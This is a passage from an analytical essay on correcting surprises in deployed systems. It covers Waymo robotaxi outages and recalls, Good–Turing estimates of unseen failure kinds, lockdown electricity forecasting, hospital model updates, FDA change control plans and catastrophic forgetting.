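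Staged degradation is limited because engineers can design its stages only for the kinds of trouble they can imagine. Spain and Portugal had a staged defence, automatic load shedding, but it was designed for a different kind of failure from the one that occurred. The expert panel now recommends modernising the defence plans to deal with fast voltage changes. Intermediate stages also rarely run, so a fault in one can go unnoticed for years.

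Spare operators, like spare power plants, help whatever the cause. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, wants the federal government to ensure that companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. The hypothetical fleet would need at least 40 operators to keep up with 80 requests a minute, but fewer than seven of them would be busy on a normal day. Sharing operators between cities is cheaper. If ten such cities share a total of 200 operators, they can clear 400 requests a minute, enough for blackouts in three cities at once. Sharing helps much less if a storm or a faulty software update affects all ten.

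The hardest requirement is that whatever disables the system must not also disable its fallback. In San Francisco, remote help depended on phone networks that the same power cut had disrupted. Waymo's own facilities also lost power, and the surge in requests delayed answers on the hotline meant to help firefighters move its cars.

Something similar happened on 4 July 2026, when robotaxis stalled in heavy traffic during the fireworks. Tow trucks could not get through the same traffic, and some removals took three to four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. A fallback without these dependencies would let a car find a place to stop out of traffic using only its own sensors, stored maps and battery. On the grid, the equivalent would be equipment that responds to voltage without operator action. Both would still depend on sensors.

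A company can also suspend service in advance, while the roads are clear and nobody is waiting for an operator. *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that Waymo agreed to pause its San Francisco service on 23 November 2026, ahead of heavy rain and unusually high tides. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had caused some traffic backups during flooding the week before. Pausing early is probably the safest fallback any of these companies has used, since the cars are already parked when the storm arrives. It works only for events that somebody can forecast, which rules out substation fires and earthquakes.

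For those events, San Francisco wants the state to require companies to have emergency plans and test them in exercises with public agencies. The requirements would grow in proportion to the fleet. Proportional staffing alone may not be enough. If the invented company doubles both its cars and its operators, the wait for an answer stays the same, but up to 800 cars are stuck after ten minutes instead of 400, and the city has the same number of junctions.

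## Does correcting each surprise leave fewer surprises?

A growing fleet also meets surprises sooner, which gives its engineers more to correct. How much the corrections help depends on how many kinds of surprise there are. Imagine two worlds in which a car meets one surprise per 10,000 miles on average. In one there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once per million miles. In the other there are 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once per billion miles. A company drives ten million miles in each world, then fixes every kind of surprise it has seen:

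| | Few common kinds | Many rare kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises in ten million miles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds seen | almost certainly all 100 | about 995 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | almost certainly none | about 990 |
| Surprise rate after the fixes | practically zero | one per 10,100 miles |

The same work removes nearly every surprise in one world and about 1% of them in the other. Waymo currently drives 4 million miles a week, so it covers ten million miles in two and a half weeks. In the world with many rare kinds, Waymo would need more than three years at that pace to halve its surprise rate, and about 22 years to cut it by 99%.

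Surprises on the road may have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which rare kinds are so numerous that together they make up a large share of the total. If they do, Koopman argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), a company may never reach acceptable safety by driving its cars and fixing each failure. The cars would also have to recognise when something is new and stay safe anyway.

Real roads presumably mix common and rare kinds. Suppose the number of kinds that occur at least once per $m$ miles grows in proportion to $m^a$, where $a$ is between 0 and 1. If engineers fix each kind as soon as it appears, the surprise rate after $n$ miles is proportional to

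$$n^{-(1-a)}$$

With $a=0.5$, driving four times as far halves the rate. With $a=0.9$, it cuts the rate by only 13%.

The number of surprises per week can rise even while the rate per mile falls. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about 2 million a week that October, according to regulator figures cited in The Independent's *Waymo under investigation after report self-driving taxis didn’t stop for school bus* (2025). Both figures have since roughly doubled or more. If a fleet's total miles and weekly miles both double, and $a=0.5$, new surprises per mile fall by 29% but new surprises per week rise by 41%. More frequent news reports of surprises are therefore weak evidence that the corrections are failing.

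### Estimating what is still unseen

Nobody knows $a$ for real roads, but a company can apply the Good–Turing estimate to its own log to find out how much remains unseen. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked out the method while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. Let kind $i$ occur at a rate of $\lambda_i$ per mile, independently of the others. The chance that it hasn't appeared after $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda_i n}$, so the expected rate of surprises from unseen kinds is

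$$U=\sum_i\lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i n}$$

The chance that kind $i$ has appeared exactly once is $\lambda_i n e^{-\lambda_i n}$. The expected number of kinds seen once, $N_1$, is therefore

$$E[N_1]=\sum_i\lambda_i n\,e^{-\lambda_i n}=nU$$

This is why $N_1$ divided by the miles driven estimates $U$, even if nobody knows how many kinds exist or how common each one is. In the world with many rare kinds, 990 kinds appear exactly once in ten million miles, so the estimate is 0.000099 per mile, or one new surprise per 10,100 miles, which is exactly the rate left after the fixes. In the world with few common kinds, no kind appears only once in the log, so the estimate is zero.

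Intuitively, this works because a surprise whose kind appears only once in the log would have been new to someone who had only the other entries. The share of such surprises therefore shows how often new kinds are still turning up.

The estimate assumes a fixed set of kinds of surprise, each occurring at a steady rate, and a new city or software release can break that assumption. It also gives harmless and deadly surprises equal weight. Finally, it treats each kind as resolved once it has been seen, which is correct only if the fix works.

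Checking a fix can take as long as finding the fault. If a kind of surprise occurs once per million miles, a fleet has to drive about 3 million miles without a recurrence before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. If the fix did nothing, the chance of going that far without a recurrence would be about 5%. Waymo could drive that distance in under a week. For a surprise that occurs once per billion miles, the same check would take 14 years.

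No robotaxi company seems to publish a log of this kind, so Waymo's recalls are the nearest substitute. They include only problems that somebody judged serious enough to report, but three of them have a history long enough to follow.

### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why some of its cars stopped and then drove on. Its software has features that keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. These features had not caused this problem until a software release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and sent the car past it.

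The fault was itself an unfamiliar combination of an old feature and a new prediction method. An update introduced it, so the company created this surprise while improving its cars.

Waymo corrected the problem quickly. It noticed a rise in such events in October and finished installing the fix on 17 November, eight weeks after the earliest known case on 22 September. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

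But cars kept illegally passing school buses. The Austin school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, some of them after the fix, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Atlanta schools had recorded nine since May 2025, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026), though that count may include cases from before the faulty release.

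One of the later cases had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators at the NTSB, describes a Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin on the clear morning of 12 January. The car then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

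The November fix may have fully corrected the fault it addressed and still been irrelevant here. A company will conclude that the fix failed if it counts every pass of a stopped school bus as the same kind of surprise, or that it has found a new cause if it counts surprises by cause, but children boarding the bus face much the same danger either way.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether Waymo's software fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. It wrote that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

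Without the total and the dates, "most" is hard to interpret, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix was complete. If there were 15 incidents in those nine weeks and 20 in the following 50, 57% would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate fell by 76%. That would be a real improvement, but incidents would still have occurred about once every two and a half weeks.

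The school-bus fault came from a changed prediction method, not from added crash data, but it is the kind of side effect that Liu, of the near-miss study, warns about. If each fix creates $r$ new faults on average, each original fault leads in the end to

$$1+r+r^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-r}$$

fixes. With $r=0.2$ that is 1.25, and with $r=0.9$ it is ten. If $r$ reaches 1, the work never ends.

Companies keep $r$ down by rerunning every old test after each update. If an update has a 0.1% chance of breaking each of 1,000 old scenarios, independently, there is a 63% chance that it breaks at least one. The tests can miss a break that causes only occasional failures. A scenario that fails one time in 100 passes ten repeats in a row 90% of the time.

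### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected the water and identified it as possibly too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and drove on. Waymo described the incident in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers the recall of 3,791 vehicles. The incident shows that a system can detect a hazard correctly and still respond wrongly.

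On the same day, Waymo changed its cars' maps and added weather restrictions to keep the cars away from fast roads likely to flood. It had no finished software remedy when it filed the recall in May, and NHTSA (2026) replied that Waymo would have to describe one in an amended report.

Unlike a repair, a limit like this protects the car from every surprise on the excluded roads, including those nobody has met, however many there are. But it has to exclude the right roads. SFist (2026) reports that about two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and because some of its cars had driven into flooded areas.

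On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), which relies on press reports. One car still blocked a flooded intersection, water disabled another, and Waymo paused the whole service at about 11 a.m. Both cars were at city intersections, but the spring restrictions applied to faster roads. If those streets were outside the restrictions, Waymo had corrected its April surprise and then met a similar one.

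This looks like slow learning. Waymo first restricted some roads, then shrank its fleet, and then agreed to park its cars ahead of the next storm, five days later. Each step cut service further, and none enabled a car to judge whether it could cross the water.

### Closed freeway lanes

The closed-lane recalls are the best test of repeated correction, because Waymo tried several remedies in one year. Its amended report to NHTSA describes the first two rounds. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added measures to make its cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and changed the software.

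The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other freeway hazards, and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

Waymo's cars were then involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (AutoSpies, 2026), which describes the latest filing. The press accounts mention no such incidents between late June and October, but don't make clear whether the filing covers those months.

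California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that the department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, and noted that the latest incidents came after corrective action. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets too.

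The department named two incidents. In one, three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) dates the Burlingame incident to 5 November, so it may or may not be the same event as the three incidents on the 9th.

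The Interstate 280 case shows how narrow a correction can be. Waymo's June software had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. The police were apparently running an ordinary traffic break outside any such zone. Emergency vehicles and open freeways are both familiar, but the fix did not cover the two together.

The Good-Turing estimate for the spring incidents depends on how they are grouped. If all 13 are one kind, the estimate is that nothing remains unseen, and a single good fix should be enough. If each day's closures are a separate kind, the log contains three kinds, each seen on one occasion, and the estimate is that the next occasion will almost certainly be new too. The second grouping is more plausible because seven cars with the same software that enter the same closure on one day are hardly seven independent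 events. It also fits the autumn incidents better. Road crews set out cones in many different layouts, so even a single category like "closed freeway lanes" can have a heavy tail of rare layouts.

It is also possible that the fix didn't work, or that a later release undid part of it. The public accounts don't describe the autumn layouts in enough detail to tell. They also don't report freeway miles, so the rate per mile could have fallen even though the two counts, 13 and 11, are similar.

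None of these 24 incidents caused a collision, but the chance of a collision per incident could still be as high as 12% (at 95% confidence, generously assuming the incidents are independent). Since the people at risk are construction workers on foot, California's caution seems reasonable.

### The crash record over the same period

Waymo's overall record has meanwhile been very good. Potter reports that the company says it has 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. Waymo counted the crashes and chose the human benchmark. In a 2024 study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles, researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human-driven cars. Other people file these claims, so they are harder for a company to undercount, but Waymo still took part in the analysis.

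Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports, based on the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew. This check is more independent, but the data on Waymo still come from reports the company is required to file.

The earlier arithmetic predicts a falling rate and a rising count for a fleet whose faults are corrected as it grows. The crash record shows this pattern, so it supports the view that fleets improve with each recall, at least for common crashes.

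The crash record is a poor measure of how the cars handle rare situations. It omits the closed-lane incidents and the school-bus violations in the 2025 recall because they involved no collisions. However, a car that repeatedly enters closed lanes can still be safer on average than a human driver, and most of the vehicles that passed the bus in Austin on 12 January weren't Waymo's.

### Forecasting demand in a lockdown

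Correction works much better when a surprise lasts. When France went into lockdown on 17 March 2020, electricity demand fell by roughly 15%. Forecasting models had learned how demand depends on the hour, the temperature and the calendar, but no past record combined an ordinary March weekday with closed offices and schools.

Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2021) describe a remedy in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*. Their starting point was a model that adds up separate effects $\varphi_j$ of the hour, the temperature and so on. They kept the shapes of these effects and let only their weights change:

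$$\hat y_t=\sum_j w_{j,t}\,\varphi_j(x_t),\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t+K_t\,(y_t-\hat y_t)$$

Here $\hat y_t$ is the forecast, $y_t$ is the demand that followed, and $K_t$ determines how far each error moves the weights. The Kalman filter calculates $K_t$ from how uncertain the weights are and how noisy demand is. The model needs few new records because it has few weights to adjust. During the lockdown, the adapted models had much smaller errors than the fixed ones.

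Suppose, as a simplified case, that normal demand is 60,000 MW and drops by 15%, leaving the old forecast 9,000 MW too high. If the model corrects 30% of the remaining error each day, the error falls to about 3,100 MW after three days and 740 MW after a week. At 5% a day, the error would still be about 6,300 MW after a week. But the faster model is less accurate when daily demand varies randomly around a steady level, because that variation shifts its forecast about 2.6 times as much as the slower model's.

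Obst and colleagues also used data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier, to anticipate what would happen on the French grid, much as a company can learn from another company's near misses.

The method suits electricity forecasting because the true demand is known soon after every forecast, the new condition lasted for weeks, and reserve plants can cover a bad forecast in the meantime. A car on a flooded road has none of these advantages. It encounters the flood once, for a few seconds, and its first error may do serious harm before the model can be corrected.

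### Updating hospital models

Hospitals are in between, since a pandemic lasts for months but a patient's outcome may take weeks to become known. In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts which patients will die in hospital within two weeks. Instead of waiting to learn patients' outcomes, they monitored whether the distribution of the model's outputs differed between recent and earlier patients. When they detected a shift, they trained the model further on recent data. Over the COVID-19 period, this kept the model more accurate than leaving it unchanged.

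That is encouraging, but the test used past records, so the model's predictions couldn't affect anyone's care, as they would in actual use. Suppose a model correctly gives a group of patients a 40% risk of dying, and doctors respond with treatment that halves the risk. The new records show a death rate of 20%. A model retrained on them will rate such patients as safer, doctors may treat them less intensively, and the death rate can climb back to 40%. Here the update itself would introduce the same mistake as in the asthma case.

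The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a medical device before its maker can sell it, and normally reviews it again if a later change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The second review protects patients from careless changes, but it also keeps an outdated model in use while the maker waits.

Congress created a way around the delay in December 2022, and the FDA set out the details for AI devices in final guidance two years later. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan has three parts:

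- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer expects to make
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests, the results the new version must achieve, and how it will reach users
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they affect one another

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use. For example, the maker of a chest X-ray tool might get permission to retrain it for new scanners if the retrained tool still finds 90% of pneumonias on the new images and its detection rate on the old ones falls by no more than two percentage points.

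Such plans speed up only the corrections that someone foresaw, and a new scanner is much easier to foresee than a new disease. If surprises come in a few common kinds, a manufacturer could soon write a plan for nearly all of them, but if they come in many rare kinds, most corrections would still go through ordinary review. Ordinary review is probably right for those corrections, because nobody has worked out the tests for a change that nobody anticipated.

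### When an update forgets

An update can also make a model less accurate under conditions it was trained on earlier. Researchers have called this catastrophic interference or forgetting since the late 1980s. Training on new records changes the same parameters that encode the old conditions, and if the training data include no old records, nothing corrects the changes that increase error under those conditions. This happened to the models that Göring and colleagues retrained on a single basin.

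An average score can hide a decline on rare cases. In the X-ray example, suppose 20 of the 2,000 pneumonias in the old test set have some rare appearance. If the updated model misses all 20, its score drops by at most one percentage point, which is within the permitted two. A plan that sets a separate requirement for each known subgroup would catch this, although 20 cases are too few to detect a moderate decline.

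The simplest protection is replay, which mixes old records into every round of training. It requires keeping the records, and hospitals may have to delete some for privacy. Another method, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2017, adds a penalty for moving the numbers that mattered most before:

$$\text{loss}=\text{error on new records}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

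Here $\theta_i$ is one of the model's parameters, $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$ is its value before the update, $F_i$ measures how strongly the old performance depends on $\theta_i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A large $\lambda$ preserves the old skills but makes new ones harder to learn. $F_i$ is also calculated from the old records, so a condition that was rare in them gets little protection.

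Engineers can instead keep the old model. Obst and colleagues combined several forecasts, giving more weight to those that had recently done well, and a grid operator could use the same scheme to keep a lockdown model in reserve. France locked down again on 30 October 2020, less than six months after the first lockdown ended. A model that had overwritten its spring weights over the summer would have had to relearn them, but a few days of errors would have been enough to bring back saved weights. For a storm that comes once a decade, the operator would have to maintain the spare model for years without any sign that it still worked.
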